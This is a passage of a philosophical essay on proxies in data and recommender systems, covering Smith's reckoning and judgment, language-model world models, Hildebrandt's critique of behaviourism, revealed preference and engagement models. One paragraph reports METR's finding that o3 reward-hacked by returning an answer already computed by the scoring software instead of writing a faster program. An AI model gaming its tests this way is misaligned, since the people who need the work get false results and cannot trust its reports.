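Smith calls what computers do "reckoning". They manipulate representations that we can interpret, but they do not understand what the representations are about. He reserves "judgment" for a thinker that recognizes objects as objects, distinguishes appearance from reality and defers to the world. Reckoning can be very impressive, and Mitchell counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions and writing complex computer code as examples.

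Judgment also requires the thinker to care about the difference between right and wrong. Here Smith follows his friend John Haugeland, a philosopher who complained that computers don't "give a damn". It is hard to say exactly what giving a damn would require of them. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* glosses the phrase as having "skin in the game", but that leaves open what it would take for a machine to have something to lose. Maya Krishnan's review in the *Oxonian Review*, excerpted by the blog enowning (2020), notes that Smith reads an ethical content into the philosopher Martin Heidegger that does not obviously come from Heidegger's own texts. Keer has a related difficulty with Smith's account, parts of which read to her like a description of a mechanism and others like a placeholder for a theory that nobody has yet.

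"Caring" could mean at least two things. In a thin sense, a system cares about an error if finding it leads the system to correct its representation to fit the world. In a thick sense, something must be at stake for the system itself. Smith requires the thick sense, but there is no agreed test for it, and a critic could always deny that a machine cared in that way.

The thin sense allows for degrees. A web browser keeps copies of pages to save time, and when a site has changed, it discards the copy and fetches the original. This is a rudimentary form of deference that programmers have built in. A robot arm that misses a wheel and reaches again defers a little more flexibly. A chemist who measures the melting point of lead as 340 degrees can suspect the thermometer, the sample or her own notes, and knows how to find out which is at fault. She might even decide that her categories are wrong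 and that what she has been calling lead is an alloy. People also vary. A clerk who stamps forms without reading them is only reckoning, and Smith describes judgment as a standard "to which human thinking should aspire", which implies that much human thinking doesn't meet it.

### Which of these claims does a critic of proxies need?

Smith's argument combines three claims that one can hold separately:

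- Data differs from the thing it is about.
- A system may be unable to represent that difference.
- A system may be able to represent the difference and still not care about it.

Gitelman and Jackson's truism that data differs from its object does not show that a particular proxy misleads, so a critic still needs evidence of that. When a proxy does mislead, the error can last partly because the system cannot represent the difference. Ruth's absence from the room changes neither the recorded minutes nor the predicted ones, so the service's program will not correct for it however long it trains. But the engineers could design the program differently, by asking subscribers for a rating the next day and training it to predict both the minutes and the rating. The program could then represent a show that people watch for an hour and regret, though only through a second proxy.

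The critic can leave aside whether machines care in the thick sense. A kitchen thermometer doesn't care about anything, and it is still a good guide to the temperature of a roast. But someone has to compare the proxy with the phenomenon and act on the result, and in most companies this would be a person. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect nothing more of human thought. One of these fears about AI applies here, because if the engineers at the video service stop wondering whether Ruth enjoyed the show, there may be nobody else in the process who wonders about it.

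### Text as a stand-in for the world

Smith published his views on reckoning in 2019, before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. The language models behind chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Their target is what people wrote, which is a proxy for how things are and can differ from it. For example, sunflowers follow the sun while they are young, but once in bloom they face east, as a reader pointed out under Keer's post. If most of the writing on the subject repeats the popular story that sunflowers in bloom follow the sun, a model that repeats it too will predict the text better than one that describes them correctly.

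Mitchell argued at a symposium in Smith's honour that Smith's criticism fits language models even better than the systems he knew. Smith had said that AI must explain how a creature comes to find objects in the world, rather than assume them. According to Mitchell, language models get the world "on a silver platter", because the people who wrote the text had already registered the objects. For example, somebody looked at the rocks in the bay and wrote "island", and the model starts from that word.

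This fairly describes where the training data comes from, but it leaves open what a model can learn from it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a board with one disc's colour changed, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. So the network had formed something that works like a board and used it to predict moves.

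Othello is a favourable case, since the list of moves completely determines the position. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a messier case by training networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed turns that a driver could make. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output contained streets that do not exist, and forcing the networks to take detours made their routes much less reliable. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues reported that a network could predict planetary orbits well without having learned Newton's law of gravity. When they adapted it to predict forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law.

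These experiments don't support the view that text-trained models only shuffle words, or the view that good predictions prove a good model of the world. They also don't answer Smith's question, because a network can represent the board without having anything that corresponds to the thought "my picture of the board may be wrong". Smith raises a version of this problem in the draft of *Computational Reflections*, where he allows that the weights of a trained network could represent relations to distant things, and then asks what would keep such representations correct.

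Philosophers also dispute whether a language model's words refer to anything. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this tradition to AI. They argue that models learn from strings of text with a history of use, and that this history may be enough to connect the models' words to the world. Smith's draft leans the other way, suggesting that Ludwig Wittgenstein would have been appalled by attempts to model meaning by associating words with other words, since the language of bricklayers involves bricks. But even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Putnam's example shows that a speaker can refer to something without being able to tell it from something else.

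### Agents that check their work

The strongest challenge to Smith comes from agents, language models with software that lets them act, such as by running programs or searching the web. Suppose the video service asks an agent to stop the app from counting short views. The agent edits the code and runs the app's tests. One test fails because a function returns 90, where the agent had predicted 0 in its notes. The agent reads the error message, drops its earlier explanation and tries another. By 2026, agents commonly write software this way.

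The agent meets Smith's conditions from 1985 to a considerable extent. The test results serve as a kind of sense organ, it can assess them and revise its plan, and its failures are usually tolerable. It also defers in the thin sense, because it gives up its own statement about the code when the code behaves differently. The swapped stick no longer provides a clear distinction either. An agent could record a stick's serial number, notice that it had changed and stop. If the owner told it about a perfect forgery, it could reply that the file had gone to the wrong stick and offer to copy it again. Smith could still say that the agent is reckoning about sticks without being committed to any of them, but that argument would now depend on caring in the thick sense rather than on what the machine can distinguish.

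Mitchell maintains that Smith is still right that nobody has even begun to work out how to build judgment. One reason she gives is that chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires without having a self for which anything is at stake. She adds "At least that's my view", and observing behaviour is unlikely to settle the question. Her other reason is easier to test. She recalls a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world. After the rooms of labelled exhibits, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell thinks that AI still can't deal reliably with this "everything else". Agents that recover from unexpected errors have narrowed the gap, at least in software, where tests are easy to run and a failed attempt does little harm.

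However, a test is another description of what somebody wants, and an agent can pass it without doing what that person wants. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, described asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster program. The model found the answer already computed by the scoring software and returned that instead of speeding up the calculation. When METR asked o3 about such behaviour, the model replied that it was not what the user wanted.

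When asked, o3 could state the difference between a high score and a fast program, but that knowledge did not control what it did. Its behavior is therefore hard to explain as a failure to represent the difference. Whether o3 has anything at stake makes no difference to the person who needed the program, and the same would hold at the video service. An agent in charge of Ruth's home page could read her complaint that she keeps watching quiz shows she doesn't enjoy and explain the problem accurately to an engineer, but it might still recommend the quiz shows if its task was to increase minutes watched.

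## What does it mean to invert the relation between proxy and world?

Hildebrandt criticizes people who no longer distinguish minutes watched from enjoyment. The agent in charge of Ruth's home page could still tell the two apart, but these people take the minutes to be real and "enjoyment" to be a loose word for minutes watched.

Hildebrandt (2017) had raised a related complaint about education in *Learning as a Machine*, where she questioned the behaviourist assumptions of learning analytics, a field that uses records of students' activity to study and steer how they learn. Behaviourism is a family of views that explains humans and animals by observable behaviour rather than inner states. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, she argues that behaviourism often reverses the relation between concepts and their proxies. Her examples of such proxies are producing saliva for appetite,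 ticking boxes on a screen for consent, and firing neurons for thinking.

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov collected saliva from dogs and measured how much they produced. On the usual view, the saliva is evidence that a dog has an appetite, and it can be misleading evidence because some drugs make a dog salivate whether or not it wants food. On the inverted view, the saliva is what exists and "appetite" is an imprecise name for it, so a drugged dog that salivates as much as a hungry one has just as much appetite.

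Hildebrandt (2022), in *The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML*, a set of talk slides, explains the inversion by analogy with proxy voting, in which a principal authorizes a proxy to act for her. Inverting the relation makes observable behaviour the principal and the everyday concept its proxy. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, describes this as the belief that "chunks of measurable behaviour are what is real" and that our vague concepts are abstractions from them.

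This belief would make some legitimate complaints impossible, as the example of consent shows. European Union law requires consent to be informed, so a user who ticks a box because the company misled her about it has not validly consented. If consent were only a loose name for ticking the box, nobody could make that complaint. The tick would define consent, just as Bologna's golden tagliatella defines the correct width of the pasta, so it could not misrepresent it. The slides raise the same worry about fairness. Suppose a bank measures fairness by whether it approves the same share of loans in two districts, and it reaches 60 per cent in each by approving applicants in one of them at random. Someone who thinks "fairness" just means equal shares could not say that the bank treated those applicants unfairly.

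### Belief, goal and effect

"Inversion" could refer to at least three things at the video service:

- **An inverted belief:** an engineer thinks that minutes watched are what is real and that "liking" is a vague description of them.
- **An inverted goal:** the company pursues minutes watched as its goal, whatever its staff believe about liking.
- **A causal process:** the service changes its subscribers until what they want fits what it measures.

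Hildebrandt does not make this division. She uses "inversing" both for the belief and for universities that set out to produce good research and end up chasing publications and citations. She also says that recommenders partly create the preferences they are supposed to discover, though she does not call that inversion.

Each of these can happen without the others. Managers who consider minutes a crude measure may still pay bonuses for them. If the home page offers Ruth quiz shows every night, she may lose interest in rivers even if no one intended that or equated minutes with liking. Each also requires different evidence. A bonus scheme shows what a company pursues but not what its engineers think liking is, and Hildebrandt's charge of behaviourism depends on what they think.

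### From what we observe to what exists

Hildebrandt traces the inverted belief to a confusion. It is modest to say that we have access only to what we can observe, but much bolder to say that only what we can observe "exists and/or matters". Written out in full, the reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. We can observe what people do, but not their appetites, wishes or thoughts.
2. Only what we can observe exists.
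3. So a word like "appetite" refers to observable behaviour, if it refers to anything.
4. People use such words vaguely, whereas instruments record behaviour exactly.
5. So replacing the words with the records makes our knowledge more precise and loses nothing.

She thinks developers may find the belief attractive because of the promise of precision. But the second step does not follow from the first. Neptune was pulling Uranus off its predicted course long before astronomers identified it in 1846, so its existence did not depend on anyone observing it.

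The version with "matters" is harder to dismiss, because what matters depends on a purpose. The engineer who uses Ruth's 42 minutes to plan network capacity can ignore whether she enjoyed them without being wrong about what exists. Hildebrandt's "and/or" therefore joins a claim about what exists, which is nearly always wrong, to a claim about what matters, which is often reasonable.

The first step is also open to question. Hildebrandt borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that a wink can be described as a rapid contraction of the muscles around the eye. The description is accurate but leaves out what makes the movement a wink. Someone across the table usually sees the wink straight away, without inferring it from a contraction. Hildebrandt connects this with the *Methodenstreit*, a dispute over method that began in the nineteenth century. Some scholars wanted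 the study of society to find laws like those of physics, while others thought it had to understand what actions mean to people.

A critic of inversion can accept that some of these concepts do not name something hidden in the head. A twelve-year-old and her mother may tick the same box with equal willingness and understanding, but EU data protection law does not let the child consent on her own to an online service's use of her data. Consent in this sense is partly a legal status, which a brain scan could not detect. This also explains why Hildebrandt can list firing neurons beside saliva and ticked boxes. Neurons are inside the head, but someone who says that "thinking" is only a sloppy name for their firing has still replaced a concept with something measurable.

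### Is a purchase a proxy for anything?

Hildebrandt considers the objection that clicks and purchases are themselves events in the world, so a system that learns from them directly, without anyone labelling them as signs of liking, may need no proxy. For example, a shop that wants to predict purchases can record purchases, which don't seem to stand in for anything else.

She replies that this overlooks the step that turns an action into a record, as when Ruth's evening became a row. In a shop's database, buying a blender as a wedding present and buying one to make soup produce matching rows. Hildebrandt calls it "naturalization" when people forget this step and treat the discrete record as the action itself.

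Her reply is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the shop wants to know. A warehouse manager deciding how many blenders to stock needs to predict purchases, whether the blenders are for weddings or soup. The row still isn't the purchase, but the shop can check it against its bank account and deliveries, and they rarely disagree. The objection therefore largely succeeds for the manager's purpose. But when the shop concludes that the first customer likes kitchen gadgets and shows her a food processor, it is using her purchase as a proxy for her taste. Pointing out that the purchase really happened does not help here, because a real thing can still be a proxy, as a crash-test dummy is.

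The objection also does not commit anyone to the inverted belief, since one can say that purchases are real without denying that tastes are. Hildebrandt would agree that purchases are real, because she does not think that things people have made are unreal. In her Bielefeld slides, she recalls the philosopher John Dewey's observation that an artificial lake is not an imaginary one.

### Bridgman's case for starting with the measurement

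The physicist Percy Bridgman had a good reason to tie concepts to measurements. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Albert Einstein asked how anyone would check, and his answer implied that observers moving relative to each other could disagree without either being wrong. Bridgman wanted no other concept to surprise physicists in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his 1927 proposal that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". He accepted that measuring a table with a rod and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations and so, strictly speaking, involve different concepts of length.

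An operationalist at the video service would define one kind of liking by minutes watched and another by the rating a subscriber gives the next day, and give them different names. If "liking-by-minutes" means only that the player ran for 42 minutes, nobody can conclude from it that Ruth was pleased. The company also could not advertise that it knows what its subscribers like, because that claim uses "like" in its everyday sense. An advantage of strict operationalism is that it rules out the sort of overstatement Hildebrandt objects to.

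Inverting the relation also makes it hard to explain why one measurement is better than another. *Operationism again*, a contribution to a dispute over what Bridgman meant, gives the example of a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his belly that both read 37. The match means nothing because no underlying concept connects the two operations. Two thermometers that both read 37 do support each other, but only because we take both to measure temperature. Suppose the engineers subtract the minutes when nobody has touched the remote control for three hours, and say that they now have a better measure of liking. Unless they have an idea of liking distinct from both the old measure and the new one, they can say only that they have changed the number.

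Few people seem to have held the strict view for long. According to Suppe (1998), in *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1961)*, behaviourists in the social sciences adopted Bridgman's position and transformed it "beyond his recognition", and he increasingly distanced himself from them. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, says that Bridgman's statement "cannot be taken literally". In the same essay, Skinner treated a toothache as a real physical event even though only one person can feel it. He opposed explaining behaviour by a separate, non-physical mind.

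Skinner, one of the three founders of behaviourism Hildebrandt names, did not believe that only publicly observable things exist. She says only that behaviourism "often" inverts the relation, and in a footnote she exempts the work of the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, but Skinner seems to need an exemption too, at least from the claim about what exists.

### Preferences without minds

Economists still use a version of this view. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers only through their choices, an approach now known as revealed preference. *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics* describes his aim as ridding economics of psychological concepts that had no empirical basis.

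Suppose that apples cost £1 each and loaves £2. A shopper spends £10 on six apples and two loaves, although two apples and four loaves would also have cost £10. By choosing the basket with more apples when she could afford the other, she has revealed a preference for it. Samuelson then required choices to be consistent. If x and y are different baskets, p and q are the prices on two occasions, and p·x is what basket x costs at prices p, the rule is:

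If she buys x when p·y ≤ p·x, then whenever she buys y, q·x > q·y.

In words, someone who has chosen x over y buys y only when x would cost more. The next week the price of a loaf rises to £3, and the shopper spends £14 on two apples and four loaves, although six apples and two loaves would have cost £12. This breaks the rule, and an economist can tell from her receipts without asking what she prefers.

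Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the view that preferences and beliefs are "nothing but constructs re-describing people's behaviour". They reject this view, which they consider out of fashion in psychology but still influential in economics. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena that we cannot observe, like electrons. Physicists infer electrons from their effects, such as tracks in a detector, but don't treat "electron" as a loose name for the tracks. Dietrich and List also reject the radical view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of thoughts.

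*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) illustrates this with a riot. If a man joins a riot against the government, his action reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. It does not reveal that he wants a new government, because he may just think it is dangerous to stay out. Similarly, Ruth's choice to play a quiz show reveals that she would rather play it than not, in that room and with her son beside her, but not whether she likes quiz shows.

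Defenders can grant much of this. Economists may treat "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of choices, just as physicists give "work" a technical meaning. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, defending what they called "mindless economics", argued that standard economic models make no claims about the brain, so findings about the brain cannot refute them. This position leaves the study of minds to others without denying that people have minds.

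Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes slightly more to critics who say that economists cannot interpret choices without appealing to what people believe. Suppose Ruth plays a film called *The River*, thinking it is a documentary about the Danube, and it turns out to be a thriller. Recording that she chose a thriller over a documentary would be misleading, because she did not think a thriller was among her options. Thoma accepts that economists must appeal to some mental states to describe the options, but maintains that preferences can still be patterns in the choices people make among them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against this revival and lists several other philosophers on each side.

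We can assess Hildebrandt's thesis without settling that debate. An economist who calls a pattern of choices a "preference" has defined a new use of the word, which doesn't invert anything. The problem arises if she then concludes that people are better off because they have more of what they "prefer". That conclusion uses the word in its everyday sense, and she hasn't argued that the pattern tracks it. A video service takes the same step when it reports that subscribers like its new home page on the grounds that they now watch for longer.

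### Can prediction do without inner states?

Engineers have a simpler defence, that they only want to predict. Crump Lab's *Behaviorism*, a chapter of an online textbook on cognition, notes that some prominent behaviourists thought they could predict and control behaviour without a theory of how cognition works. It cites machine learning at YouTube as a modern example. The natural sciences give this attitude some support. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, introduce papers on whether machine learning gives prediction without explanation, and mention that machine learning is used to find rare celestial objects and forecast weather patterns earlier.

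Hu and colleagues' television recommender works whether or not anyone can say what the numbers in its lists mean. If adding a measure of enjoyment left its predictions unchanged, an engineer who only wanted to predict viewing could reasonably leave enjoyment out. Leaving it out would not commit her to any view about whether inner states such as enjoyment exist.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, goes further. He sees "no practical difference" between a stimulus that leads to a response and a stimulus that leads to a hypothetical mental state and then to the response. This holds as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose that Ruth watches three quiz shows in a row. She may like them, or the next episode may start automatically while the remote control is out of reach. Either way, we would expect the same behaviour next Tuesday. But if the service turns off automatic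 play, we would expect her to get up and start the next show only if she likes them. A claim about her inner state can therefore help to predict behaviour, which is the behaviourist's own standard. An engineer who leaves such claims out may do well on the June records and badly after the next redesign.

### Is nudge theory behaviourist?

Hildebrandt extends the charge to behavioural economics and nudge theory, which recommends arranging choices so that people tend to choose well, for instance by putting the fruit at the front of a cafeteria. She describes it as grounded in the "behaviourist psychology" of Daniel Kahneman. This is the weakest part of her history, because Kahneman's best-known work explains judgements by mental processes, which someone who thought that only behaviour existed could not do. In 1983 he and Amos Tversky described to participants a woman called Linda, who was bright,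 outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most participants judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky explained that people had judged how well the description fitted a mental stereotype instead of how probable each statement was.

Kahneman also collected evidence that choices can be a poor guide to experience. In an experiment published in 1993, he and his colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial and 90 seconds in another, with the water warming slightly during the last 30 seconds of the longer trial. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Kahneman distinguished the experience itself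 from what people remember and choose, and so moved away from the idea that choices are all there is.

Nudge theory needs the same distinction. Calling a person's choice biased means that it departs from what she would choose with better judgement, or from what is good for her. Someone who believed that her preferences were just her choices could not call any single choice a mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which also refers to more than what people do.

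Hildebrandt has a point about method, because the people who design nudges commonly test them by counting how many people took the fruit, and may never ask why. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* also criticises nudge theory and the older theory of rational choice for treating society as a collection of separate, predictable individuals. That could be a serious fault, but it is different from inversion. Hildebrandt prefers the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer to Kahneman. Gigerenzer regards rules of thumb as intelligent adaptations to an environment, not as errors. He and Kahneman disagree about how well such rules serve people, but both explain behaviour by how people think.

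### Do engineers believe it?

Hildebrandt concedes that people who work on targeted recommendations are "probably aware" that their data are only proxies, but says it is not in their interest to admit this because it would undermine the business model that pays them. People who conceal a fact generally do not believe its opposite, so the concession weakens her diagnosis of a false belief. Her 2023 paper weakens it further, because the developers it describes hold the usual view of the relation between proxy and world, if a little too confidently. They choose proxies pragmatically, assuming they already know what a risk is and merely have to translate that knowledge into something a computer can process.

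Published work by engineers mostly fits this description. Covington and colleagues admitted that they seldom observe whether YouTube's users are satisfied, and Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees worried about whether their targets captured the right concept. In learning analytics, which Hildebrandt criticized in 2017, Bergner (2017), in *Measurement and its Uses in Learning Analytics*, teaches practitioners that psychological measurement is "a process for making warranted claims about states of mind". He distinguishes manifest variables, such as length, from latent ones, such as a mental state, and asks whether psychological constructs really exist. However, these authors have the time and incentive to be careful, and people may talk differently in a product meeting.

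Downes comes nearer to the inverted belief. He writes that technologists keep using behaviourist methods because technology cannot respond to "made-up phenomena", such as intentions, that we cannot detect or measure. Yet he also separates behaviourism as a theory of mind from the management of behaviour. Discussing Hero K12, a product that automates slips for late pupils and rewards good conduct, he denies that using such methods makes anyone a behaviourist. In another post he uses the word for any single-minded focus on test results, which would make it a description of a goal.

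Suppose Ruth writes to a video service to say that she doesn't enjoy quiz shows, in a month when she has watched more of them than ever. An engineer who has inverted the relation would answer that she must enjoy them, because enjoying them is just watching them. An engineer who only acts as if he believed this would agree that she has a point, and explain that his job is to increase viewing time. A third might say that people are often wrong about their own tastes and that her viewing is better evidence than her letter. This answer can sound like the first, but it treats her viewing as evidence of her enjoyment, so it could turn out to be false. It is quite often right, because people say they like documentaries more than they do.

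All three engineers might leave Ruth's home page unchanged. Hildebrandt could therefore drop her claim about what engineers think and say only that the service is designed as if liking something were nothing more than spending minutes on it. A design can depend on an assumption that nobody on the team believes, just as a tailor may cut a thousand identical jackets without thinking that customers are identical. Hildebrandt would then no longer need the engineers to be behaviourists, but she would need another explanation of why the company keeps the design.

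Sales may be part of the explanation. According to Hildebrandt, targeted advertising is easier to sell on the assumption that behavioural data disclose "our deepest intentions, desires, and vulnerabilities". An advertiser who accepts this overestimates a proxy but has not inverted the relation between proxy and world either, because data can disclose a desire only if the desire is something other than the data. Hildebrandt compares the sales pitch with the "motivational research" of the 1950s, whose practitioners, she says, mainly succeeded in persuading advertisers that they could persuade everyone else.

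The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If engineers believed that liking is nothing but watching, a good argument might change their minds. But if they pursue watch time because it is easy to record and brings in revenue, they could accept every argument against behaviourism and still leave the home page as it is. Hildebrandt urges developers to wake from their "behaviorist dreams", but the remedy she develops at most length is legal. She wants the law to change companies' incentives, for example by requiring them to disclose when a recommendation is meant to increase their own revenue.

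## What can a click show about what a person wants?

If the video service gave up watch time as a goal and its engineers tried to learn what Ruth likes from a year of her clicks alone, they would face the same problem as with her viewing record. Different states of mind could have produced each click. She may have clicked on a quiz show because she loves quiz shows, or because she was too tired to look further down the page.

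How much engineers can learn from a click depends on how likely the person was to click even if she wanted something else. Suppose Ruth clicks on a quiz show 80 per cent of the time when she wants to watch one, and 60 per cent when she would prefer something else but can't be bothered to look for it. If the engineers consider the two cases equally likely beforehand, a click should raise their estimate that she wants the show from 50 per cent to only 57. Telling her sister about the show would be much stronger evidence. If she does that 20 per cent of the time when she wants to watch it and 1 per cent when she doesn't, it should raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 95. If two states of mind lead to clicks equally often, the engineers can't tell them apart from clicks alone, however many they record.

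In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) name this difficulty, which arises when the real goal involves a mental state that the data does not measure directly. They take the word "inversion" from the natural sciences, where inverting means working back from an effect to its cause. Hildebrandt criticizes a different kind of inversion, and an engineer who had inverted the relation in her sense would not see an inversion problem.

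Sonar is the model case. A submarine commander can't see the surrounding water and has only the times that pulses of sound take to return. An echo after two seconds means an object is about 1,500 metres away, because the pulse travels there and back at roughly 1,500 metres per second, depending on the seawater's temperature, pressure and salinity. Echo times are plainly not a picture of the water. Clicks are easier to misread because they seem to need no interpretation, and because psychology has no equation as good as the one for sound.

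*The Inversion Problem* also describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. This works well for milk, but the owner can't stop eating Doritos once a bag is open, and so buys only small bags. The pantry detects how quickly they run out and orders large ones. This doesn't benefit the manufacturer, which makes money only if owners like their pantries enough to buy another. Data from experts can have the same problem. Developers usually train software that reads X-rays on radiologists' reports of earlier X-rays, and some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift. A program that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

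### A viewer in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn the problem of the Doritos into mathematics. A user receives a stream of items, such as videos. Her "system 1" reacts impulsively to the item in front of her, while her "system 2" thinks ahead. The model treats the preferences of system 2 as her real ones and uses four quantities:

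- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next, whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

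Her session has two phases. As long as system 2 is interested, each item gives her a net benefit of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she would like to leave, but she stays for as long as each item sets off the impulse to see another. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Putting the phases together:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

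welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes the session longer and the user worse off. The user's System 2 can foresee this, and she does not open the app if her welfare would be negative.

To see what a company would observe, set W at 1 and start with content that has no pull on system 1:

| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
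| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 5/6 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Drawn out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Very hard to stop watching | 0.95 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these changes lengthen the session from 5 items to 10. One doubles the user's welfare and the other two cut it by half or more, but an engineer who counts items can't tell which has happened. The last row shows the user who goes "cold turkey". As p rises, her sessions lengthen to a maximum of 15 items, at which point her welfare is zero. If p rises any further, she stops coming.

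Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this model, the content that maximizes session length leaves users worse off than other content the company could have offered only if it is more moreish than the best content for them, or if it holds their interest for longer but gives them less per item. The second would happen if the maker of the radiator video spread three minutes of advice over ten episodes. Ruth would deliberately watch them all because she needs the heating.

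They also work out when engagement is a good guide, which is when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds a and v always lies within b of some typical value v₀. Then a company that maximizes session length costs its users at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

compared with the best it could have done for them, where T is the session length under that best content. With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, where the best content yields about 10. A service that offered only bread-making tutorials of similar quality might meet these conditions. Nor is moreishness always harmful, because a gripping series can also be a better one. If v rises along with p, from 3 towards 4, the user's welfare climbs from 10 to about 11.5 before it starts to fall.

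The model contains no data, so it cannot be used to measure how moreish a real service is. It mainly shows that a company can fail to make its users happy even when that is all it wants. But the model rests on an assumption about which of a person's preferences count. Regret can be as poor a guide as impulse when it comes from a sense of what one ought to enjoy. At breakfast Ruth may wish she had watched the film about the Danube, even though shouting answers at the television with her son may have been the best part of her day.

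### Choosing in a hurry

If impulsive behaviour is a worse guide to preferences than considered behaviour, algorithms that learn from impulsive behaviour should make larger errors. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction for one kind of error: favouring people from one's own group.

In a laboratory experiment, participants chose among films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers' names, so that some suggested a member of the participant's own group and others an outsider. They also randomly selected some participants to choose in a rush. On average, participants preferred films recommended by members of their own group, and rushed participants did so more strongly. The researchers then trained a recommender on these choices. It ranked outsiders' recommendations lower when trained on rushed choices than when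 trained on unhurried ones. Because the researchers randomized both the names and the time pressure, neither the quality of the films nor the character of people who tend to rush can explain the result.

In their formal model, haste lowers the value a reader places on an outsider's post when she decides whether to respond. A post worth 2 on the model's scale gets a response 88 per cent of the time. If haste halves its value to 1, the rate falls to 73 per cent. A program that ranks by responses will therefore put the outsider's post below an insider's, even if the reader would have enjoyed both equally.

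The trained recommender showed more detectable bias than the participants' own choices did, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. An individual choice depends partly on group bias and partly on accidents, such as a film poster that caught someone's eye. The recommender predicts the average response to items that look alike in its data, and averaging removes most of the accidents but leaves the bias.

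Agan and colleagues then compared two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranked posts by a user's friends and learned from scrolling and clicking, which people do without much thought. People You May Know suggested new friends, and users said they were more deliberate about these choices. Participants in the United States reported how much they wanted to see each post, and posts they wanted more tended to rank higher. But among posts they wanted equally, those by friends of their own race ranked higher than those by friends of another. The gap was large enough that own-group posts from the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high, on average, as out-group posts from the next quarter up. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India with Hindus and Muslims.

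The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought users give to the behaviour recorded in the data. Participants might also have exaggerated their interest in posts by friends of another race to look unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that nobody had told participants the study was about discrimination, and that the same pretence should have made the friend suggestions look biased too. That is a good reply unless people feel more obliged to be even-handed towards existing friends than towards strangers.

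### The songs nobody rated

Even if we could explain Ruth's clicks perfectly, we would not know what she would think of most of the catalogue, because she has never seen most of it. She can respond only to what appears on her home page, which causes exposure bias. She then chooses which of those videos to watch or rate, which causes selection bias. Neither bias would matter much if the missing responses resembled the recorded ones.

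Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, had a rare chance to compare the ratings people chose to give in ordinary use with the ratings the same people gave to randomly chosen songs. LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, let listeners rate the song that was playing from one to five. In August and September 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. Of the 35,786 people who took part, the main comparison used the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs from the set in ordinary use.

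Ratings of four and five were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs that listeners had chosen to rate. This difference came from the selection of songs rather than a change in listeners' opinions. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both by choice and as part of the random set, and the two ratings mostly agreed.

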